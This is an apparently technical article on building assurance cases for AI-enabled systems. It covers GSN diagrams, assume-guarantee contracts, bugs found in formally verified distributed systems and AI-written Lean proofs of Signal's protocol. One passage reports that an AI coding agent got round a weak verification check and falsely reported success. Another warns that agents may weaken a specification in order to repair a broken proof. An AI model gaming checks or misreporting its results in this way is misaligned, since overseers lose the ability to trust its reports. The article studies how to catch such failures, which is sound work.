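# Combining Formal Proofs with Tests, Documents and Human Review in One Assurance Case for AI Systems

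## Assurance cases, proofs and assume-guarantee contracts

An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the top claim is about safety. Regulators and customers ask for one where a failure could kill people or cost a lot of money, as with aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices. Engineers now also write assurance cases for machines that contain trained neural networks.

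Part of the evidence may be formal, meaning that somebody has analysed a model or program mathematically and a machine has checked the result. The rest is non-formal and includes tests, simulations, field data, supplier specifications, document reviews and expert judgement. For an AI system, the non-formal part is usually much larger. Somebody still has to show how the two kinds of evidence combine to support a claim about the whole system, for example how a theorem about a brake controller and a test report on a camera together support a claim about a car.

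A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. The developer reviews the case before submitting it, and a certification authority then accepts or rejects it. Yu and colleagues say that reviewers often have to find the argument in the text before they can judge it, and that some end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning.

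### Claims, argument and evidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that justify some of those claims. The argument proceeds in steps, each deriving a parent claim from child claims or from evidence, up to the top claim.

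Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most common way to draw such an argument. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN uses few shapes, and a small example covers most of them.

In a GSN diagram for a car that must brake by itself for an obstacle, a rectangle at the top holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, such as "The car brakes whenever an obstacle is 10 m away or nearer". A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, a short description of the reasoning, which here is "Argument over the camera and the brake controller". Arrows run from the strategy to two more goals, "The camera measures distance to within 1 m" and "The controller brakes whenever the measured distance is 11 m or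 less". A circle under the camera goal, called a solution, refers to a test report, and the circle under the controller goal refers to a proof. An oval beside the top goal, marked A for assumption, contains "Visibility is at least 50 m". Another box could give context, such as the kind of road.

Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones mean "in the context of". Loops are not allowed, because a goal in a loop would support itself. The Working Group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the assumption of 50 m visibility covers both the camera and the controller and need not be repeated for either.

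The author draws arrows from the two lower goals to the upper one to assert that if the lower claims are true, the upper claim is true as well. GSN cannot check this, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. If the author had written 10 m instead of 11 m in the controller goal, the diagram would look just as well formed, but an obstacle at 9.8 m could then give a camera reading of 10.6 m, which is inside the permitted error, and the car would not brake. A reviewer has to notice the problem and can then record it as a defeater, a stated reason why a claim or its evidence might be wrong. The 2021 edition of the standard has notation for drawing such challenges.

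A real case of this kind is much larger than the sketch, even for a narrow function. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete GSN safety case for the neural network in a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator, on rural roads. It follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning parts of autonomous systems, which requires 34 separate artefacts: data sets, logs, requirements, test results, inspection reports and the arguments themselves. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning that it got its behaviour from training, not programming, and all the verification evidence for it comes from tests. Borg and colleagues chose testing over formal verification because testing was much more mature for networks like theirs.

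### What a proof settles and what it leaves open

Tests are much easier to obtain than proofs, but testing alone would take too long to establish the very low failure rates that critical systems require. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is roughly an even chance that it will survive another *n* hours. Critical aircraft systems have to fail less than about once in a billion hours, which is about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel for that many hours in total would still take more than a century.

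If analysis of the design has made an assessor 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* failure-free hours of testing are grounds for expecting about 10*n* more. The same testing therefore supports a much longer prediction when someone has analysed the design first, and formal methods are the most thorough way to do that.

In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and states the property that ought to hold. A program then examines every behaviour the model allows, and either confirms the property or produces a run that breaks it. Engineers often find such a run more useful than a confirmation. With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, a person writes the proof, now with a lot of automatic help, and the program checks every step. The proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, such as every possible camera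 reading. A successful result from either method shows that all behaviours of the model satisfy the specification.

Neither result can establish that the specification expresses what people meant, that the model matches the world, or that the trusted base works. Each of these needs non-formal evidence.

A proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. A controller that always holds the brake on satisfies "brakes whenever the measured distance is 11 m or less", and a proof assistant would accept a proof of that. Borg and colleagues saw this danger in their own system and required it to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They treated braking for a pedestrian who is not there as a separate hazard, which could be fatal and which the driver could do almost nothing to counteract. A proof could not have shown them that the "only if" was needed. Their evidence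 for the requirements came from a hazard workshop and a formal inspection of the requirements document. Reviewers read the document separately from assigned points of view, then went through all of it together. Those who had raised problems later checked the corrections. Bloomfield and Rushby call this work validation and distinguish it from verification, which compares a design or program with its specification. Verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate.

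Model fidelity is how closely a model matches the world. In a model of the car, pressing the brake slows the vehicle, the obstacle is a point, and visibility is a single number. On a real road, the brake discs may be wet and the fog may be patchy. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers' assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole undertaking. A proof inside the model cannot check these assumptions because it takes them as given. Checking them requires measurements of the real system and its surroundings. Simulations cannot replace those measurements because they are also models. Borg and colleagues report that synthetic images particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, which contained no pedestrians.

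The trusted base is the set of tools, translations and hardware that must work correctly for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the proof checker, the translation from program text to mathematical model, the compiler and the processor. Engineers can shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it. For example, some automatic solvers produce a certificate with each answer, which a simpler program can check without relying on the solver. People have found bugs in software whose developers had proved important parts correct. The evidence about tools is mostly a record of tests and past use, and Bloomfield and Rushby list the efficacy of tools among the assumptions that testing has to support even in the most critical systems.

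In an assurance case, both proofs and test reports depend on conditions. The author needs a uniform way to write these conditions down so that someone can check whether one part of the argument establishes what another part assumes.

### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) that requires a component to deliver the guarantee G whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares contracts with datasheets. A sensor's datasheet, for example, gives its accuracy and the temperature and supply voltage within which that accuracy holds. The idea has roots in the program logic of Floyd and Hoare and in later work by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) gave it a general mathematical form for systems that mix software with physical parts, as part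 of the European project SPEEDS.

The contract can be defined using only sets. A behaviour is a complete record of every quantity of interest. For the car, these are the visibility, the true distance, the measured distance and the state of the brake. A component is the set of behaviours it can show, and connecting two components leaves the behaviours that both allow. A and G are also sets of behaviours. A component implements the contract if, in every environment that keeps within A, it shows only behaviours in G. The largest such environment is A itself, so it is enough to check that every behaviour of the component that lies in A also lies in G. In other words, A ⇒ G must hold for every behaviour of the component.

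The contract imposes no obligation when A is false, so in thick fog the camera may report any distance and still satisfy its contract. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) therefore evaluates a contract to FAIL only when the assumption holds and the guarantee does not, and to ACTIVE when both hold. Evidence for A ⇒ G is of little use to an auditor without evidence for A.

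**Refinement** is the relation by which a stronger contract can stand in for a weaker one. The contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when

A′ ⇒ A  and  (A ⇒ G) ⇒ (A′ ⇒ G′).

The stronger contract must hold in all the surroundings the weaker one covers and guarantee at least as much there. A camera with an error of at most 0.5 m whenever visibility is at least 40 m can replace the one in the example. A camera with an error of at most 0.1 m that needs at least 80 m of visibility cannot, because the car would have no usable reading when visibility is between 50 and 80 m.

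**Composition** derives the contract of a whole from the contracts of its connected parts. For (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) the result is

assumptions: (A1 ∧ A2) ∨ (A1 ∧ ¬G1) ∨ (A2 ∧ ¬G2)

guarantees: (A1 ⇒ G1) ∧ (A2 ⇒ G2).

The guarantee is straightforward because each component satisfies its own implication, so the pair satisfies both. The assumption is harder to read, and some stored copies of the papers have lost its negation signs, which changes its meaning considerably. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an open-source tool that computes with contracts, calls A1 ∧ A2 the stem and the other two parts failure terms. In a failure term, a component's assumption holds but its guarantee does not. It is not obvious why a system's assumption should allow for that.

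The answer comes from a principle of Abadi and Lamport, which Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, take as the starting point for composition. Each component, together with the world outside, must form a valid environment for the other component. Call the system's unknown assumption A. Wherever A holds and component 1 satisfies A1 ⇒ G1, the assumption A2 must hold. A can therefore include a behaviour only if A2 is true in it or component 1 has broken its contract in it, which means A1 ∧ ¬G1. The same reasoning with the components exchanged requires A1 or A2 ∧ ¬G2. The weakest assumption that meets both requirements is

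(A2 ∨ (A1 ∧ ¬G1)) ∧ (A1 ∨ (A2 ∧ ¬G2)).

Multiplying out gives the stem and the two failure terms. A fourth product, in which both components fail, adds nothing to them.

The failure terms are harmless, because a component that implements its contract never produces the behaviours they describe. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) likewise states that a run satisfying the composed assumption either satisfies both original assumptions or is one that the composed guarantees rule out. The terms also spare the outside world from having to supply what a component already provides. Suppose G1 implies A2, so that component 1 supplies what component 2 relies on. In any behaviour where A1 holds, either G1 holds, in which case A2 does too and the behaviour belongs to the stem, or G1 fails and the behaviour belongs to the failure term A1 ∧ ¬G1. The composed assumption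 is true in both cases, so the outside world has to supply only A1. With A1 ∧ A2 alone, it would also have to supply A2, even though component 1 already does.

Two components also cannot establish each other's assumptions without independent support. If both A1 and A2 are false, all three terms are false, so the composed contract carries no obligation. GSN's ban on loops guards against much the same circular reasoning.

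### A camera and a brake

In the car's diagram, the camera's contract has the assumption that visibility is at least 50 m and the guarantee that the measured distance is within 1 m of the true distance. The controller's contract has no assumption (A2 is always true), and its guarantee is that the controller brakes whenever the measured distance is at most 11 m.

With A2 true, the composed assumption simplifies to A1 ∨ ¬G2, which means that either visibility is at least 50 m or the controller has failed to brake at a reading of 11 m or less. A designer can drop the failure term. This makes the assumption more demanding and the contract slightly weaker, so any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the weaker one. For the guarantee, suppose visibility is at least 50 m and the true distance is at most 10 m. The measured distance is then at most 11 m, so the controller brakes.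 The measured distance is an internal signal that doesn't matter outside the car, so the contract can now omit it. The system's contract is then that if visibility is at least 50 m, the car brakes whenever the true distance is at most 10 m.

Incer and colleagues built Pacti to do this kind of elimination automatically for contracts, including those made of linear inequalities, so that the result contains only the inputs and outputs of the whole system. A mismatch between parts then shows up in the calculated guarantee. With a camera whose error may reach 2 m, the same calculation guarantees braking only up to a true distance of 9 m, so the system's contract no longer follows, although the GSN diagram would differ by only one digit in one box.

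An operation called the quotient reverses this calculation. It derives the contract of a missing part from the contracts of the whole system and the existing part. For this car, it gives the 11 m threshold. In good visibility, a reading of 11 m is compatible with a true distance of 10 m, so the controller must brake at that reading. Incer and colleagues have commercial relations in mind. An integrator can build one component, give a supplier the contract for the other, and know before delivery that the two implementations together will meet the specification.

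Each statement in the argument now has a place, and its place largely decides what evidence it needs.

| Statement | Place in the contracts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller brakes at readings of 11 m or less | Controller guarantee | Proof about the program, plus tests and records for the compiler and processor |
| The camera's error is at most 1 m when visibility is at least 50 m | Camera assumption and guarantee | Tests on the road and in simulation |
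| The two contracts together give the system's contract | Composition and refinement | Calculation that a machine can check |
| Visibility is at least 50 m | Assumption left over for the whole system | Operating limits in the documents, and a monitor in the car |
| Braking at 10 m is what safety requires | Choice of the system's guarantee | Hazard analysis and expert review |

The last row is questionable. A car travelling at 50 km/h and decelerating at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop, so it could satisfy its contract and still hit the obstacle. Either the assumptions should include the speed limit or the 10 m figure is wrong, and only someone who thinks about actual road conditions will notice the problem.

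A proof suits the controller because the program text determines its behaviour. For every reading of 11 m or less, the program issues the brake command. Whether the command slows the car depends on the hydraulics and tyres, so a fuller case would give the vehicle its own contract.

A proof about the camera's distance error would need a precise mathematical description of everything a camera may see on a road. Nobody has one, so the evidence has to come from tests. Tests of trained networks measure failure rates, whereas the contract must always hold. Borg and colleagues set testable requirements for their pedestrian detector. The system must locate pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm of their actual position, but it may miss up to 7% of those within 50 m. Industrial safety standards allow far fewer failures. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing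 AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, put the target for the most demanding safety functions at one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, and the usual misclassification rate of trained models at between one in ten and one in a thousand. The contract does not close that gap, but an auditor can use it to see exactly which statement the test report must support, and for which visibility, so that results from a sunny test track at noon cannot pass for evidence about dusk. Some researchers also attach probabilities to the contracts themselves.

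No component of the car can guarantee 50 m of visibility, so that assumption remains after the contracts are composed and becomes a condition on use. Adler and Klaes describe the same situation in a factory, where an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat and so assumes that the heat is detectable through their clothes. No other component can guarantee this, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. The car's operating documents state the visibility limit, and a monitor switches the function off or slows the car when visibility drops. The monitor is another component, with its own contract and tests.

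If the supplier changes the camera, the engineers check whether the new contract refines the old one. If it does, the calculation based on the old contract still holds, because composition preserves refinement, and they only need new test evidence for the camera. To find the evidence they must replace, they need trace links, which record the requirement, model, test or proof that each claim depends on.

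The example leaves out time, which real contracts for moving machines must include. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) work through an emergency brake whose contracts constrain whole sequences of moments. A supervisor decides whether the car moves, slows or stops; the vehicle's speed follows the command to within half a metre per second at the next step; and a third component predicts the remaining clearance. Most of the numbers are illustrative, apart from the distances that count as urgent (10 m) and as a warning (15 m). The earlier study from which they adapted the example had assumed that the urgent and warning conditions each go away again and again. Narter and colleagues noticed that the two could then alternate forever, one starting as the other ended, and the car would never move. They replaced the assumption with a stronger one, that the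 road is again and again free of both conditions at once.

Contracts also help investigators find what failed after an accident. Suppose a car in service does not brake for an obstacle 9 m away, and the investigators have the logs and an independent measurement of the true distance. If visibility was 80 m and the camera reported 12 m, the camera's contract failed, and the test evidence was wrong or insufficient. If the camera reported 9.5 m and the brake stayed off, the controller's contract failed despite its proof, and the investigators should suspect the compiler, the processor or the model behind the proof. If visibility was 40 m and the camera reported 12 m, neither contract failed, and the investigators should talk to whoever was responsible for the visibility limit and its monitor.

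## Bugs in verified software and the 2026 Signal proof

Researchers can find out how much the limits of a proof matter in practice by looking for bugs in software that has been proved correct. A 2017 study did this for programs with human-written proofs. By 2026, AI agents were writing proofs far too long for anyone to read, and the bugs found in 2017 are a good guide to what people should still read.

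### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these systems, several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service continues when one crashes. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol and Verdi uses Raft to make the group behave like a single server. Programmers find both protocols very hard to implement correctly. Chapar is a simple database meant to keep causes and effects in order, so that anyone who can read a reply can also read the request. The systems range from 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

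Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation and noted what the proved code relied on. They then ran the systems under a fuzzer, a program that disturbs the network and disk in ways the operating system allows, such as delivering a packet twice or cutting a write short. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in total.

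| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code around the proved part | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Fonseca and colleagues found none of the bugs in the protocols, despite searching there for more than eight months. In one year's reports for four unverified systems in real use, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

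Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the clients. Verdi's developers had assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When the call returned only part of it, the server crashed. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A client could inject extra commands by putting a line break in a request. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can drop or duplicate packets. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

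In contract terms, A ⇒ G still held, but the assumption A was false, so the guarantee G no longer followed. Chapar's developers said nearly the same thing in their reply, that causal order is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold. They were right about the theorem, but someone running the database would still have received wrong answers.

One bug in this group was in code that Verdi's tools generated from the proved program. When a server recovered after missing more than 500,000 requests, a function on another server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The function computed the right list, but the model had no limit on memory.

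The tool bugs were more alarming, because they could make a wrong program look verified. IronFleet came with a copy of its automatic prover, Z3, that could not start because the package mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. The build tool read the line with the error count, which was zero, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. It therefore passed every program, including those that asserted a plain falsehood. A separate bug made the verifier report success if the user interrupted it. Neither bug was in the part of the software that checks proofs.

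The specification bug in IronFleet is the only one that developers disputed. IronFleet's servers recognise a request that arrives twice and execute it only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require it. The developers replied that they had known this and that their definition of correctness did not include it, and they added a comment to the source code. A programmer relying on the proof could still easily have expected it to guarantee that behaviour. The specification bug in Chapar was simpler. A test program should have checked that a photo was present whenever the post announcing it was present, but it checked the post twice and so could never fail.

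Fonseca and colleagues turned the seven-line experiment into a method called negative testing. Their tool disables random pieces of the program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, either the missing piece was unnecessary or the specification is incomplete, and a person has to decide which. Finding the IronFleet gap this way took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function they started from. They also proved consequences of the specification and checked whether those consequences were reasonable. For IronFleet's example counter application, they proved that the specification allowed the counter to reach any value after a single operation, which anyone can see is wrong without reading the specification.

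Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues say they may have missed bugs in parts of the trusted base that they examined less closely. But the bugs they found were concentrated in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically total a few hundred lines. Their test kit, which tests only such parts, detects 13 of the 16.

They also explain why the proved parts did so well. A proved component can violate its specification's intent only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching one. Two people are unlikely to make matching mistakes by chance. That protection is weaker if one AI agent writes both the program and the specification, because the agent can misread a standard and put the same error in both.

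*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such defects from a project in which AI coding agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proof. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, was correct for only one set of parameters. A key derivation had values in the wrong order but passed every proof obligation. An agent also got round a weak check and reported success. IronFleet's build tool had let wrong programs through by accident, but an agent that keeps trying until a check accepts its work is quite likely to find such a flaw.

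### What DeepMind proved about Signal

In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (November 2026) announced a much larger proof, mostly written by AI agents. It concerns libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol. In Kohli and Chaudhuri's system, AlphaProof Code, agents built on Google's Gemini models do the proof work, and Lean checks the result.

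The work took four weeks. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that DeepMind had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller portions of the code, and that Google would not disclose the cost. The four weeks are therefore a poor guide to what another company would have to spend.

The proof covers the compiled program for ARM processors running Linux. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, but someone still has to describe the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first wrote Lean definitions of the instructions, registers, memory and system calls, and of how a Linux process runs. The agents and researchers then drafted specifications for the cryptographic part of libsignal. About 1.2 million lines of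 Lean cover the mathematical reasoning about the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary gives a different total, "over three million", but even that is too many lines for anyone to read in full.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof covers PQXDH, which lets two people agree on an initial secret even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. The properties are confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. For example, if someone briefly gains access to the keys on a phone, earlier messages should stay secret, and the conversation should become secure again afterwards.

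The proof does not cover the low-level cryptographic components, which it replaces with contracts and assumptions, or the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware notes that someone could add code to the app that copies messages, and a proof of this kind would probably not catch it. The same article also concludes from the proof that "Signal is safe", a much broader claim. An assurance case for that claim would also need evidence about the app, the phone, how updates reach the phone, and how users confirm whom they are talking to.

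Even within the scope, the name of a property can mislead. PQXDH protects confidentiality against future quantum computers, but its authentication still depends on certain problems being too hard for ordinary computers. An assurance case that calls the connection "post-quantum secure" would have to distinguish confidentiality from authentication.

The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the work found no new vulnerabilities in the parts examined. A specification that was too weak would have given the same result, so DeepMind also checked the specification using human review and old bugs.

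### Testing a specification against old bugs

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the researchers worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. When the proof was complete, agents audited it and flagged about 1% of the code base for people to look at again.

The researchers also put two real bugs that had long been fixed back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. The Indian Express and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* give a somewhat different account, in which the system examined older versions with known flaws, detected the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

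An auditor should ask whether the agents failed to prove the program secure or proved it insecure. If they failed to prove it secure, the program may be at fault, or the agents may have missed a proof that exists. A proof that the program is insecure removes that doubt and shows that the specification excludes the flaw, which is important to check when nobody has used the specification before.

Contradictory assumptions could still make the test unreliable. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if two of the assumptions about the low-level components were incompatible, Lean could accept proofs both that the flawed code is insecure and that it is secure. It is therefore worth having the agents also try to prove the flawed version secure. If they succeed, something is wrong with the specification or the assumptions.

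Two old bugs also test only the parts of the specification that they violate. The experts who wrote the specification may have had those bugs in mind, since Signal had already fixed them. Negative testing, as Fonseca and colleagues practised it, partly makes up for this by damaging the program in places nobody has thought about. Old bugs have the advantage of being mistakes that programmers really made, and a mature library's change history contains many of them. A team could withhold some of them from the specification's writers and use them to test the specification afterwards, much as people who train neural networks keep test data separate.

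### What is left for people to read

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) concludes that AI output therefore cannot compromise soundness. But the kernel is still software, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). An auditor can run a second checker over the whole proof without understanding any of it.

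The same article describes an even longer proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean checked the code and declared full confidence in it. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians have agreed on what it states for more than a century. For the Signal proof, by contrast, people had to decide what "secure" should mean for a particular library on a particular kind of processor.

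According to Libnanews, about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description in the Signal proof have to be taken on trust. That is 0.4% of 6.5 million lines, but at 50 lines to a page it fills more than 500 pages, about as long as the air traffic control safety cases that reviewers already struggle to read. DeepMind's researchers found this part the most laborious, and most of their effort went into specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their paper: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

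Other teams report a similar division of labour. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to help verify 16,700 lines of cryptographic code with 237,000 lines of Lean. The agents wrote proofs on their own, but experts still had to design and review the formal specifications based on the published standards. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also places the bottleneck in specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the two research teams' experience supports it.

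Reviewers of an AI-written proof should spend their time on the specification, the model and the list of assumptions, and leave the proof steps to the checker. They should not let the agents alone decide which lines are important, because an agent's opinion that 1% of a code base deserves a second look is non-formal evidence and may be wrong. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and software can trace the definitions its statement uses. People should read these axioms and definitions even if no agent has flagged them. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers test specifications they did not write, and the same independence is valuable in a reviewer.

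Each assumption on the list needs its own evidence in the assurance case. Engineers can test the processor model by running the same instructions on it and on a real chip, then comparing the results. The evidence that a cipher is hard to break is mostly that cryptographers have tried for years and failed. The contracts for low-level components can sometimes be proved separately. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in Signal. The verification took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in recorded AI model fees, after people had supplied the top-level contracts and a library of trusted facts.

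That proof does not by itself remove an assumption from DeepMind's, because CryptoProver works on source code with a different verification tool, whereas DeepMind's theorem is about compiled code in Lean. Somebody would have to show that the first proof's guarantee implies the second's assumption, and that the compiler preserved that guarantee. Both proofs would also have to cover the same version of the code. When CryptoProver verified a library for the ChaCha20 cipher, for example, it covered the portable version but not the variants that use a processor's faster vector instructions, so the proof gives no guarantee to a user whose phone runs one of those variants.

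Reviewers also have to repeat their review when the software changes. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's new key-changing code. These proofs run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code. If agents can repair a broken proof after each change, reviewers need to reread only the specifications, definitions and assumptions that the agents changed. They should also rerun the verifier on the old bugs, since the easiest way to repair a proof is often to weaken what it has to prove.

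## An unmanned aircraft and a secure entry station: two ways to put a proof into an argument

A reviewer who has read a proof's specification and assumptions still has to fit the proof into the rest of the assurance case. The simplest way is to put "proved, see file" in a GSN solution under the relevant goal. An auditor then cannot see what the proof assumed or whether the theorem means the same as the goal.

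Two research groups have made the connection more explicit. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and their colleagues left the proof in its own tool and wrote software that turns the tool's output into a GSN argument. At the University of York, Simon Foster, Yakoub Nemouchi and their colleagues moved the assurance case into a proof assistant, next to the theorems it relies on.

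### The Swift autopilot

The Swift is an electric unmanned research aircraft at Ames. A pilot on the ground can fly it by radio or let the autopilot follow a list of waypoints, and can take back control at any time. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) wrote part of a preliminary safety case for it. For safety, the flight team relied mainly on keeping the aircraft away from people. If both radio channels and the autopilot failed, the aircraft would spiral down inside the test range. Denney and colleagues still included the autopilot in the safety case because flights beyond the pilot's sight would depend on it.

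They wrote the upper part of the case by hand. Its top goal is that the Swift is safe for a specified site, mission, configuration and set of weather conditions. The argument below it narrows from hazards during descent to failures of the electronics, then the software, then the autopilot. Some of the evidence at these levels is unrelated to software. For example, the flight-day procedures are evidence that maintenance mistakes will not disable the actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces.

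The lowest handwritten goals concern the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevator, which pitches its nose up or down. One is "Implementation of PID controller is correct for Aileron control variable". A PID controller is a standard formula that calculates a correction from the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

### From a goal to a proof and back

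A prover cannot work with the word "correct", so someone must first formalise the goal. For the ailerons, the formal version is `has_unit(output->m_aileron_m1p1, desired(aileron))`, which means that the named variable holds a desired aileron setting. AUTOCERT, the verifier, also needs assumptions about the values that enter this part of the program. The aileron goal has 20, including that the variable `m_heading_rad` holds the aircraft's current heading and that the autopilot is in the mode for following a line between two waypoints.

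AUTOCERT then works backwards through the source code. It uses a library of patterns for expected calculations to find where the program computes each quantity and what that quantity depends on. The aileron setting depends on the roll error, the difference between the current and desired roll. The desired roll depends on the heading error, and so on back to the aircraft's distance from its planned line.

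At each step, AUTOCERT generates verification conditions, which are formulas that must be true for the step to be correct. Many are about angles. For example, when a heading error falls below −180°, the program adds a full turn, and a proof must show that the result is still a heading error. The aileron requirement produced 51 verification conditions and the elevator requirement 13. Five automatic theorem provers, used together, proved them all.

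AUTOCERT writes the variables, line numbers, dependencies, verification conditions and axioms to a file, with links to the proofs. Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, explain how to turn this file into an argument. They use a pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks. Its top goal is that a formal requirement holds at a certain place in the code. Usually AUTOCERT breaks this requirement down into verification conditions or into requirements on other variables. If it can't, a person has to inspect the code. Each verification condition leads to a goal that a proof exists, with the prover as context and the proof as the solution. Each requirement on another variable starts the pattern again from the top. The software fills in the blanks using a table that matches them to entries in AUTOCERT's output.

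The software then attaches the finished tree to the handwritten diagram. In the 2011 version, the author marks the goal where the tree belongs with a label such as "autocert:1". In AdvoCATE, the group's assurance-case editor, the author can start AUTOCERT from the goal. If no prover has proved a verification condition, its goal appears with a diamond, GSN's sign for an unfinished branch, so an auditor can see the gap. Another program collects the requirements and assumptions from the diagram and uses them to write AUTOCERT's input file. This makes it less likely that the diagram and the proof are about different things.

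Denney and Pai report in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that they and their colleagues have used AdvoCATE in real safety projects for unmanned aircraft. Researchers later used it for an inspection rover.

Generated arguments are long. The software produced 152 of the 220 claims in the Swift case, and those 152 concern just 51 lines of code, about three claims per line. Denney and colleagues warn that a case this detailed may grow faster than the software it describes. AdvoCATE can hide the lower levels so that a reader sees only the steps that connect a requirement to the code.

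The number of claims is also a poor measure of progress. In the 2011 study, hazard coverage was 74% by one metric, the share of hazard-related claims that the case had fully developed. But nearly all of those claims came from a single hazard, and the case had developed claims for only two of the 14 hazards on its list. Denney and colleagues note this and recommend giving both figures.

### What "proved" leaves open on the Swift

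One of AUTOCERT's patterns treats the roll controller's output as a desired aileron setting whenever its input is a roll error. The proof therefore shows that the controller receives the right kind of quantity. It would catch a programmer's mistake of passing a pitch error to the ailerons. But even with all 64 verification conditions proved, an auditor cannot conclude that the autopilot will steer the aircraft properly, because the proof does not show that the controller's settings keep the aircraft stable.

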